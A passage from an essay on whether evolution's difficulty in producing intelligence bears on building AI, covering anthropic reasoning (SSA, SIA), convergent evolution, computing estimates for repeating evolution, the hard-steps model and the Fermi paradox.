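Premise 3 relies on confidence in engineers that has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone with enough of this confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution. Shulman mentions the precedents of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are hard for evolution to produce but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. He therefore treats evolution as setting an upper bound on how difficult a problem is for us.

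Both versions share premise 2, and two hypotheses illustrate why it matters. According to Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. According to Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops human-level intelligence.

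These are extremes, and each combines a claim about how brains improve with a claim about how often intelligence evolves. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, life might hardly ever get beyond single cells, but brains might improve smoothly once they exist. Intelligence would then be very rare and premise 2 would be false, but this would give engineers little reason to expect building AI to be hard, since they don't need to reinvent the cell.

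### What our own existence shows

Under SSA, if the reference class contains only evolved intelligent beings, our evidence that intelligence evolved here has a likelihood of 1 on both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds between them.

The proviso that there are enough planets means that Hard Intelligence is a serious possibility only in an enormous or infinite universe. If the universe contained only, say, 10^30 planets with life, Hard Intelligence would give a chance of about one in 10^970 that intelligent life evolved anywhere, and our existence would be overwhelming evidence against it. Many cosmologists consider an infinite universe plausible, so we can't dismiss Hard Intelligence just because it requires so many planets.

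SIA gives a completely different result, because there are about 10^1000 times as many observers who could be us if Non-hard Intelligence is true, a factor that ordinary evidence could hardly outweigh. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if biology favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence was false. The same problem arises in the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, where the evidence comes from physics instead of biology.

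SIA favours some intermediate difficulty of evolving intelligence, rather than the easiest possible, because it counts only observers with our evidence. We find ourselves on a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce us, in a galaxy where we see nobody else, and fewer observers would be in that position if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom think that allowing for the possibility that we are computer simulations could lower the estimated frequency of intelligence to some orders of magnitude below once per solar system, but that is still nowhere near as rare as one planet in 10^1000.

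Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, says that he is fairly sympathetic to SIA and so to the idea that intelligence evolves easily. Someone who isn't sure which rule to use can average their results, weighted by credence in each rule, as Carlsmith suggests for the Presumptuous Philosopher. If you start with even odds on the two hypotheses and give SSA and SIA equal credence, SSA leaves Non-hard Intelligence at 50 per cent and SIA raises it to almost 100, so the weighted average is about 75 per cent. This gives premise 2 some support, but all of it comes from a philosophical rule rather than any fact about evolution.

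### A class that includes animal minds

The SSA result depends on leaving animals out of the reference class. If we include them, being human is itself evidence, because most observers might have been animals. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that every planet with animals has 10^15 of them with minds over its whole history, and that any planet where human-level intelligence evolves also has 10^11 people, whatever they look like. Suppose also that intelligence evolves on half of these planets if it is common, and on one in a million if it is rare. Even the one-in-a-million rate is far higher than Hard Intelligence implies.

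Let f be the fraction of planets where human-level intelligence evolves, h the number of people on each of those planets, and a the number of animals with minds on every planet. The likelihood of being a person is then:

likelihood = (f × h) ÷ (a + f × h)

About one member of the reference class in 20,000 is a person if intelligence is common, but only one in 10 billion is if intelligence is rare. Being human therefore favours the hypothesis that intelligence is common by a factor of about 500,000.

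| Rule and class | Factor in favour of common intelligence | Probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, people only | 1 | 50% |
| SSA, people and animals | about 500,000 | 99.9998% |
| SIA | 500,000 | 99.9998% |

SSA with animals in the reference class gives nearly the same answer as SIA, as long as animals greatly outnumber people. Animals then make up almost the entire class on both hypotheses, so its size barely changes and dividing by it makes almost no difference to the odds. That leaves only the number of people to affect the odds, as under SIA.

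The agreement ends if people outnumber animals. Suppose that every civilisation spreads through space and eventually contains 10^20 people. Nearly every member of the reference class is then a person if intelligence is common, but one in 11 is a person even if intelligence is rare, so our being human favours the hypothesis that intelligence is common by a factor of only 11. Taking into account that we live early doesn't change this factor, because early people make up the same proportion of all people on both hypotheses. SIA still gives a factor of 500,000.

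Adding animals to the reference class weakened the conclusion of the doomsday argument. Here it creates evidence where there was none before, even though we have only changed which observers we count.

One reason to include animals is that intelligence comes in degrees, so any line between people and other animals is hard to justify. But with the wider class, being a person in the example is 20,000 times as likely if no animal has a mind as it is if all of them do and intelligence is common. We would then have strong evidence that animals have no minds without having studied any. Anyone who rejects that inference should be just as suspicious of the factor of 500,000, which comes from the same reasoning.

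### What SSA can learn from other species

Even with only intelligent beings in the reference class, some of the history of life still counts as evidence under SSA. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on all planets with observers like us and that it evolves on only 1 per cent of them. You then notice that bats have it. The probability of echolocation having evolved here is 1 on the first hypothesis and 1/100 on the second, so the odds in favour of the first rise from even to 100 to 1.

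The evolution of echolocation on Earth is evidence of how easily it evolves, because observers can exist on a planet without it. This evidence applies only to planets that already have whatever intelligence requires, since observers can exist only there. A list of evolution's successes is also a poor guide to its general power, because it leaves out things no animal has evolved, such as a nuclear reactor.

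We can ask whether an ability that our ancestors needed also evolved in species that are not our ancestors. Biologists call the independent development of similar features convergent evolution. A selection effect guarantees that observers will find each necessary ability at least once, in their own ancestry, but not that they will find it anywhere else.

Octopuses are the most striking case. Their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, with more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. They remember, communicate visually and use tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. It examines the bowl, goes back to its lair several times, and finally pulls out the cork.

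Crows and ravens belong to a line that separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without being trained to. Moravec reports that birds do some kinds of learning with parts of the forebrain that mammals don't have, which is evidence that these abilities evolved separately. Elephants are closer relatives, and we shared an ancestor with them about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks elephants with the great apes because they use tools, have a sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors.

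None of these animals has human-level intelligence, but they narrow down where the difficulty in evolving it could be, which makes it less likely that there is one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that you give a probability of 40 per cent to intelligence not being hard to evolve and divide the other 60 equally among three places where a nearly impossible step might lie: before the first nervous systems, between these and the intelligence of a crow, and between a crow and a human. Finding several clever animals on separate branches practically rules out the second place. The remaining possibilities keep their relative probabilities, so the probability that intelligence isn't hard to evolve rises from 40 to 50 per cent.

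This is a much smaller change than SIA produces, but it comes from observation. Shulman likewise finds that the likelihood ratios under SSA are not extreme, so the answer still depends a good deal on your initial probabilities. In his reply to critics, Chalmers agrees that octopus intelligence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and that selection effects don't undermine this evidence, though he adds that the issues aren't clear-cut.

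### Where the difficulty could still be

Octopuses, crows and elephants share a wormlike ancestor with us, and it may have had an obscure and very unusual genetic or physiological feature that made all the later clever animals possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many separate lines and have very different structures, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share genes that regulate development, such as PAX6. Both the opsins and these genes were already present in the common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so selection effects could conceal how difficult that was.

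Luck in evolution matters here only if engineers would also have to discover the lucky feature. A favourable arrangement of planets, or a long period without a disastrous meteor impact, might be essential to evolution but is no obstacle to someone designing a computer program. Neurons are more worrying, because computer models that predict the behaviour of individual neurons impressively well might still leave out some subtle property that intelligence requires.

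The abilities of other animals may also be a dead end. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but its methods are hard to adapt to other tasks. A crow's brain may likewise work in a way that could not be extended to human-level intelligence. In the example above, suppose that if the stretch of our own route from the first nervous systems to the intelligence of a crow was nearly impossible, there was still an even chance that clever animals would evolve by dead-end routes. Finding these animals then halves the probability that this stretch was nearly impossible instead of eliminating it, and the probability that intelligence isn't hard rises only to about 44 per cent.

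Convergent evolution provides no direct evidence about the last stage, from crows or apes to humans, because only one species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence. If the last stage were easy, we might expect several species to have completed it. But according to Shulman and Bostrom, humans have become the dominant tool-users and driven many species extinct, including all the other hominids. If the first technological species usually prevents others from following, nearly every civilisation will find itself alone on its planet whether the last stage is easy or hard. In that case, being alone is little evidence either way, and we need other evidence, such as how long the stage took.

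Shulman therefore leaves three possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from animals like the wormlike ancestor, there may be a hard step between clever animals and humans, or the ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend. The second possibility would concern an engineer most, because AI could then match the intelligence of a crow or a chimpanzee and still lack the most difficult part.

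### How much computing it would take to repeat evolution

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, the argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if there is enough computing power to repeat that evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much is needed from the number of neurons in the world, assuming that the part of artificial evolution that takes the most computation is testing each creature by simulating its brain. They start with 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, or 10^24 neurons, and multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25. They suppose that a computer has to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than life.

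The rest depends on how detailed the simulation of each neuron has to be. The table multiplies their figures for different kinds of model by 10^25 neurons and by a billion. FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) are the usual measure of a computer's speed.

| Model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
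| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | about 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | about 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a thousand times too small. It would be right only if simulating a neuron took one operation every thousand seconds, far less than any model they list requires.

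Correcting the figure strengthens their conclusion slightly. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, the Japanese K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as fast. At that rate, it would take about 100 years to reach 10^31 FLOPS, 120 years to reach 10^34, and almost 190 to reach 10^44.

Engineers could avoid much of this work, because natural selection is a wasteful way of producing intelligence. It also acts on immune systems and many other traits that an engineer can ignore, it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it may favour a less intelligent animal that needs less food. Shulman and Bostrom say that better methods might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This range is too wide to be much use, since saving 25 orders of magnitude from the low estimate leaves 10^9 FLOPS, less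 than a laptop provides, and saving 5 from the high estimate leaves 10^39.

The computation needed also depends on how much of evolution engineers would have to repeat. If they already had something as capable as the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, they would need to repeat only about six million years. There were fewer than 10^7 people before agriculture, with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, so the population had at most 10^18 neurons. With the neuron model that needs the least computation, simulating those six million years in one year would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOPS, less than a billionth of what the full history would take.

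The best-known later estimate is in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a forecast of how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming society. One of its six comparisons, the evolution anchor, is the computation that all animals performed between the first neurons and the first humans. Cotra multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^25 operations per second to get 10^41 operations. The corrected low estimate from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs is about 3 × 10^41 operations over the year. The two estimates are close mainly because both use a very low figure for the computation in a typical animal's brain.

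Cotra's multiplication covers only Earth, where evolution succeeded, and leaves out planets where it failed. If evolution produces human-level intelligence on one suitable planet in a million, anyone who repeated it blindly would need about a million attempts on average, which raises the total to 10^47 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors*, review criticisms of the estimate and allow for selection effects to raise it by up to the same factor. Simulating an environment could add even more computation. The environments they consider include some that add almost none and, at the other extreme, a molecular simulation of the whole Earth, which would take 10^60 operations.

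A contributor to the online discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* replies that the anchor is only an upper bound, so the report doesn't depend on it. But the Earth's total is an upper bound only if one planet's worth of evolution is normally enough to produce intelligence, which is premise 2. Under Hard Intelligence, the bound would be about 10^1041 operations. The increase would be much smaller if the improbable steps came before nervous systems, because engineers could skip them. The evidence from octopuses and crows is therefore also relevant to the computing estimate.

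In his reply, Chalmers points out that engineers don't have to copy the actual history of life, since any similar process that produces intelligence would do. But he gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role because of doubts about complexity and selection effects. He relies mainly on the prospect of simulating a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

AI itself now provides good and more direct evidence that human-level AI is feasible. The best systems of late 2026 write working software, solve research-level problems in mathematics and complete tasks that take skilled people many hours, although researchers disagree about whether any of them has reached human level in general. But these systems don't show that intelligence was non-hard to evolve. Engineers made them without repeating evolution, by training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data,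 much of it written by people, who had already evolved. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, engineers on that planet could still find a much quicker way to produce it. The success of today's AI makes it less likely that workable designs for intelligence are rare, but it is very little evidence about how often evolution finds one.

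## What the timing of evolution says about its difficulty

All evolved observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, but they don't all find that it took more than four billion years. The time it took on Earth is therefore evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, even under SSA.

### Carter's argument

In 1983 Carter compared the time humans took to appear on Earth, nearly 5 billion years, with the total time the Sun will burn steadily, about 10 billion years. These times differ by a factor of only about two, although the first depends on mutation and natural selection and the second on how fast a star uses up its hydrogen.

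Carter compared the Sun's lifetime with the average time evolution would take to produce intelligent observers if a planet like ours stayed habitable forever. If this average time were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we would expect to find ourselves on a young Earth. The two could be about equal, but Carter thought this an unlikely coincidence between unrelated processes. If the average time is much longer, most planets like ours never produce observers, and the few that do usually produce them after much of the habitable period has passed. This matches our situation, so Carter concluded that the average time is far longer than the habitable period and that observers like us are rare.

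Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, updated the argument to account for the Sun getting brighter. The brightening may make the Earth too hot for us in about one billion years instead of five, in which case we arrived after about five-sixths of the available time.

### The hard-steps formula

A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter compares it to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

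Let T be the length of the habitable period, and suppose that a hard step has a small, constant probability λ of happening per unit of time. The chance that it happens within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is nearly λt when λt is small. If we know that the step happened during the habitable period, the chance that it had happened by time t is λt ÷ λT, or t ÷ T. The rate λ cancels out, so a hard step that happened is equally likely to have happened at any time in the period, however improbable it was.

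For n hard steps, the chance of completing all of them by time t is proportional to t^n. If they have to happen in a fixed order, the chance is smaller by a constant factor, which also cancels. Given success, the chance of finishing within the first fraction x of the habitable period is therefore:

probability of finishing by fraction x = x^n

We appeared at an x of roughly 0.8. With three hard steps, 51 per cent of successful planets would finish at least as early as ours. The figure falls to 21 per cent with seven steps and about 1 per cent with 20, so 20 hard steps would make our arrival surprisingly early. On average, the n steps are evenly spaced, and the last comes at a fraction n ÷ (n + 1) of the period. Carter inferred one or two hard steps when he thought that half the Sun's lifetime remained for life on Earth. Now that he thinks only a billion years remain, he prefers five or six,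 though he allows four to eight.

The data don't allow a much more precise estimate than that. The likelihood of finishing at exactly our time is proportional to n × x^(n−1). At x = 0.8, it is highest for four or five steps, only about 10 per cent lower for seven steps, and half as high for one step.

The economist Robin Hanson, who developed Carter's model in the 1990s, uses an example about picking locks to show why the time that hard steps take in successful attempts doesn't reveal how hard they are. In a simple version, a burglar has one hour to open three locks in turn by trying combinations at random. The first lock takes a minute on average, the second ten hours and the third a hundred hours. He succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts. When he does, the first lock has usually taken about a minute, but the second and third have taken about 20 minutes each, and he has about 20 minutes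 left. Timing successful burglaries therefore wouldn't reveal that the third lock is ten times as hard as the second.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that researchers have also used the same model since 1953 to describe cancer, which can require several unlikely mutations. They have confirmed the power law in the timing of cancers, and sometimes use it to infer how many mutations were needed.

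The paper also describes "try-once" steps, at which a planet either succeeds immediately or fails for good. The Earth's original mass and chemical composition might be examples. Such a step adds nothing to the exponent n, so it does not affect the timing even if only one planet in a trillion passes it.

### Which observers count

Carter treats us as a random sample of "comparable intelligent observers" at other places and times. Planets without observers don't enter the calculation, so his formula is conditional on observers having evolved. The formula also gives every planet with observers the same weight, as if each had only one. This is appropriate if the reference class includes only people who live soon after their civilisation appears, and if these early populations are about equally large everywhere.

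A wide class containing everyone who ever lives gives more weight to planets with larger total populations. Brewer and colleagues prefer to weight by population in a similar problem about types of star, because individuals, not civilisations, have memories and evidence. If every civilisation keeps a constant population until its planet becomes uninhabitable, civilisations that appear earlier have more members in total. The chance that a random observer belongs to a civilisation that appeared by fraction x of its planet's habitable period is then (n + 1)x^n − nx^(n+1).

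| Number of hard steps | Chance of an arrival as early as ours, weighting planets equally | The same chance, weighting planets by population |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 82% |
| 7 | 21% | 50% |
| 20 | 1% | 6% |

Weighting by population makes an early arrival less surprising and raises the best fit from four or five hard steps to eight or nine. The new estimate depends on a guess about how long civilisations last, so the number of hard steps is less certain than it might seem when calculated from fossils and the Sun's brightness.

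Including the planets of longer-lived stars in the reference class has a greater effect. The chance of completing n hard steps is proportional to T^n, where T is the time a planet stays habitable, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is 1,000 times as likely to complete three of them. If small red stars have planets as suitable as ours, nearly all observers live near such stars and our position is very unusual. Restricting the class to planets of Sun-like stars avoids this problem, but it would also disappear if the planets of red stars are poor places for life.

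### The early start of life

Life seems to have begun soon after the Earth had oceans. This is weaker evidence that life begins easily than many people have taken it to be, because if intelligence usually needs about four billion years to evolve once life exists, only planets where life started early will have observers by now. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found that the early start somewhat favours the view that life arises easily, but that the answer depends mainly on the prior. The evidence is compatible with an arbitrarily low chance of life arising.

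Their calculation used fixed values for the time intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treats this time as unknown too. His model has one constant rate at which life begins and another at which living things then produce intelligent observers. The habitable period runs from the first known oceans, 4.404 billion years ago, until plants die out in about 0.9 billion years, so T is 5.304 billion years. He compares a world in which life begins very fast with one in which it is a hard step. To avoid choosing a prior for the second rate, he calculates the lowest odds that any value of it would give. If a is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life, and life appeared early enough, these are:

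minimum odds in favour of a fast start = T ÷ 2a

Undisputed microfossils from 3.465 billion years ago give odds of about 2.8 to 1 in favor of rapid abiogenesis. Disputed chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago raise the odds to 8.7 to 1. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping 2025) uses a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, and finds odds of 13 to 1. Statisticians often call odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence.

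The hard-steps model gives the same figure. The minimum occurs when intelligence is a hard step, so a fast start to life means one hard step and a slow start means two. We are about 1.7 times as likely to appear as late as we did with two hard steps as with one. The first of the two would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the 4.4 billion years before us, so the chance that it falls in the first 0.2 billion is less than 5 per cent. Multiplying 1.7 by this chance gives about 1/13.

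Kipping shows that his result hardly depends on when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, since the odds are at least 11.3 to 1 whatever the date. They would still be 10 to 1 if an unknown civilisation had appeared 535 million years ago, and could drop to 9 to 1 if life began on Mars and travelled here. He also warns that the date of the common ancestor comes from recent work and may not hold up, and that a fast start on planets like the Earth would not make life common if such planets are rare.

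These variations matter less than his model's assumption that only one step separates the first life from intelligence. Suppose four hard steps followed the origin of life. If the origin was also hard, it was the first of five hard steps, and the first of five normally comes early. The odds in favour of a fast start then fall to about 5.6 to 1. Evidence for several later hard steps therefore weakens the evidence that life begins easily. Even 13 to 1 would not persuade someone who had considered a fast start a thousand times less likely than a slow one.

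Intelligence itself took billions of years to evolve on Earth, so Kipping's earlier analysis rules out a very fast process. But it gives only 3 to 2 odds that intelligence would rarely appear if we could rerun Earth's history.

Published calculations of this kind have used different likelihoods, which looks like a disagreement about the effect of selection. Brewer and colleagues show that two of them are compatible. They apply their rule to a simplified model without a separate step for intelligence. Let λ be the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet, N the number of such planets, T the habitable period, t the time from the Earth's formation until now, and a the time until life began here. The likelihood is proportional to the product of three factors:

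| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−NλT) | The chance that life begins on at least one planet |
| (1 − e^(−λt)) ÷ (1 − e^(−λT)) | The chance that life on a planet began before now, given that it begins at some time in the habitable period |
| λe^(−λa) ÷ (1 − e^(−λt)) | The probability density for life beginning at time a, given that it began before now |

Brewer's 2008 analysis used only the third factor, while a simplified version of Kipping's uses the second and third. With their illustrative values of 0.5 billion years for a, 4.5 billion for t and 10 billion for T, the third factor alone favours a rate of two origins of life per billion years over a rate close to zero by about 3.3 to 1. The second and third factors together favour the higher rate by about 7.4 to 1. Neither figure is wrong, but anyone who uses the third factor alone has to account for the present date in the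 prior instead.

The first factor is close to 1 unless λ is so low that life would probably have begun nowhere. It therefore excludes only values that low, and the other two factors still allow very low rates. The derivation also assumes that every planet with life has the same number of observers and that their dates don't depend on λ. Brewer and colleagues concede that population may depend on when life began.

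### Several transitions at once

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to four transitions. In its main example, Earth becomes habitable 4.2 billion years ago and life begins 3.8 billion years ago. Eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, appear 1.8 billion years ago, and sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago. Intelligence appears at about the present, and Earth remains habitable for another billion years.

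Each transition has its own unknown average waiting time. The model calculates how likely the observed dates are for a given set of waiting times, then corrects for the selection effect by dividing by the chance that all the transitions would fit into the habitable period. As the waiting times grow without limit, the corrected likelihood levels off above zero, so the dates can rule out very fast transitions but not extremely slow ones.

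The prior gives equal probability to every tenfold range of waiting times between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10^10 billion years. The table shows how the dates change the probability that a planet like ours has a reasonable chance of completing all the transitions. For comparison, the observable universe has about 10^24 stars.

| Transitions in the model | Chance of success above 1%: prior → posterior | Chance of success above 1 in 10^24: prior → posterior |
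|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 94% → 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 84% → 30% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 71% → 11% |

In the model with all four transitions, there is an 89 per cent probability that the chance of success is below one in 10^24, in which case we may well be alone in the observable universe. The extreme figures come largely from a prior that allows enormous waiting times, because the dates don't distinguish a wait of a trillion years from one of a billion billion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend this prior by arguing that a transition might need many separate conditions to occur together, and that the improbability of such a combination grows exponentially with their number. To find instead, in the model with three transitions, an even chance that success is more than 10 per cent likely, they would have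 to rule out in advance average waiting times above about 6 billion years. They reasonably consider this too restrictive, since nobody knows enough about the origin of life to set such a limit.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' conclusion also depends on rejecting SIA, which practically rules out very long waiting times because they produce so few observers. They accept that SIA would reverse their conclusion, but point to its strange consequences elsewhere. A discovery could also change the result without settling whether to accept SIA. For example, finding a second, independent origin of life would show that the origin of life is not astronomically improbable.

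### Whether there were any hard steps

All these models assume that each transition has a constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that there may have been no hard steps at all. It examines five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest, which fits the hard-steps model's prediction of even spacing. This supports the model only weakly, because the model also allows a lot of random variation and some authors have used even spacing to decide which transitions to count as hard.

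Mills and colleagues first dispute the assumption that a transition was improbable if it happened only once. It may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lines dying out. Plants and algae photosynthesize with structures descended from captured bacteria, and biologists long thought that such a capture had succeeded only once, more than a billion years ago. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures separately within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned about them.

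A transition can also prevent its own repetition. The first organisms to make it may occupy all the available habitats and outcompete later arrivals. They may also destroy the conditions that made the transition possible. For example, life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to begin, but later organisms added oxygen to the atmosphere.

The second disputed assumption is that the environment was suitable all along. According to Mills and colleagues, people need at least 53 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much for only the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Eukaryotes and animals probably could not have evolved in the first half of that history. If so, humans would have evolved late because the Earth only recently became suitable for them, and each transition could have been likely once the conditions for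 it existed.

Carter had already considered the possibility that something outside biology fixed the date when oxygen rose. In that case, he says, the suitable period includes about a billion years in the past and another billion in the future, which still leaves room for one or two hard steps. But he thinks it more plausible that living things caused the rise, so the delay may itself be the result of a hard step. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis had evolved, high oxygen levels may have been only a matter of time. They admit that if the rise was unlikely, there are still hard steps, but they are geological rather than biological.

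Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of this objection by making two late transitions impossible until oxygen was plentiful. This raised the probability of faster transitions, but more than 60 per cent of the posterior probability was still on waiting times so long that intelligence would have less than a one in 10^12 chance of evolving. The result shows that a late start is compatible with hard steps, but not that there were any, because it depends on the same permissive prior.

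Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they also need to explain why oxygen takes about as long to accumulate as a star like the Sun allows, rather than ten times longer. Part of the explanation may be that geological processes such as the cooling of the Earth's interior naturally take billions of years, so a match within a factor of two is less surprising than it would be for mutations. Observations of other planets could help settle the matter. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older planets like ours if there are no hard steps, but rare if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step.

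### What this means for engineers

An engineer who wants to build human-level AI needs to know how many hard steps there were, if any, and when they occurred. Suppose that there were five and that the last one produced us. The other four are each equally likely to have occurred at any time in the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that at least one of them occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5 per cent. The chance that two or more occurred in the 560 million years since our last common ancestor with octopuses is about 8 per cent.

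The evolution of brains probably contains only one or two hard steps, including the last. Most of the others would have come earlier, perhaps at the origin of life or of complex cells, and engineers can skip those. If Mills and colleagues are right, much of the delay came from a lack of oxygen, which computers don't need.

But a limit on the number of hard steps doesn't limit how hard each one was. For example, the last step might have been the evolution of language, which could have required a combination of mutations so unlikely that it happens on one planet in a trillion. As with the burglar's third lock, we could not tell this from the time it took.

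## Fermi's paradox and whether the Great Filter lies ahead

The timing of evolution is weak evidence of how improbable its hardest steps were. But an empty sky puts an upper limit on the combined probability of all the steps, including any we haven't taken yet.

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars, so even if each had only a modest chance of hosting a civilisation, there would be many. Some of them should have reached us or become visible by now. The Fermi observation is that we see no sign of any.

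### A product that has to be small

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) argued that a civilisation that survives long enough will probably spread, because life on Earth has filled every niche it could reach, and a few colonists are enough even if everyone else stays at home. He also expected colonists to change what they found. But Jupiter is still intact, and astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see by ordinary physical processes. Hanson doubted that aliens are keeping our region as a nature reserve. Guarding it against poachers would take a lot of resources, and the reserve would have to cover our whole galaxy, since the galaxy looks much like its neighbours.

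He lists nine steps on the way to visible colonisation. They run from a suitable star system through reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life and tool-using animals with big brains to our present stage, and then to an explosion of colonisation. We can group the steps into those before our stage and those after it:

expected number of expanding civilisations we could see = N × p × q

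Let N be the number of planets close enough and old enough that we could see an expanding civilisation from one of them, p the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation at our stage, and q the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand. The expected number of expanding civilisations we could see is then Npq. Suppose N is 10^21, the number of stars Hanson mentions. If Npq were 10, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 22,000. Since we see none, pq is probably not much more than 10^-21.

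We can't tell which factor is small by looking at the sky. Perhaps almost no planets produce civilisations but most civilisations expand, or perhaps one planet in a thousand produces a civilisation but only one civilisation in 10^18 expands. This is why Hanson thinks finding life elsewhere would usually be bad news. Suppose you think it equally likely that the whole filter lies before the origin of life, between simple life and our stage, or ahead of us. If we then found life on Mars that had begun independently, we could practically rule out the first possibility, and the probability that the filter lies ahead would rise from a third to a half.

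Even a small part of the filter would be a serious obstacle if it lay ahead of us. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson measures the filter on a logarithmic scale and calculates that if a tenth of it is ahead, we have less than a 1 per cent chance of starting a wave of colonisation. If the whole filter lets through one in 10^21, a tenth of it on this scale lets through one in 10^2.1, or about 0.8 per cent.

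### Dissolving the paradox

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that we should not be surprised to see no sign of other civilisations. They attribute the apparent paradox to how researchers usually apply the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per planetary system, the fractions of these that develop life and then intelligence, the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable, and the number of years they remain so. Most authors use a single best guess for each factor, as if they knew it exactly.

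Multiplying best guesses can make an empty galaxy seem far less likely than our uncertainty warrants. Suppose that the chance of a civilisation arising around a star is the product of nine factors, and you know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. Your best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But if you repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. This happens because several factors are sometimes low together, which makes their product far smaller than one in a billion.

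Sandberg and colleagues apply the same method to the real equation in two ways. First, they draw each factor at random from published estimates, which gives a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Then they use their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain. If life began when molecules happened to fall into the right arrangement, the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the molecules, so moderate uncertainty about their size makes the wait enormously uncertain. They model the rate at which life arises as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

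This second method gives an average of 27 million detectable civilisations in our galaxy but a median of 0.32, because a few cases with huge numbers of civilisations raise the average. The table shows the probability that we are alone, before and after accounting for different versions of the Fermi observation.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
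| No civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
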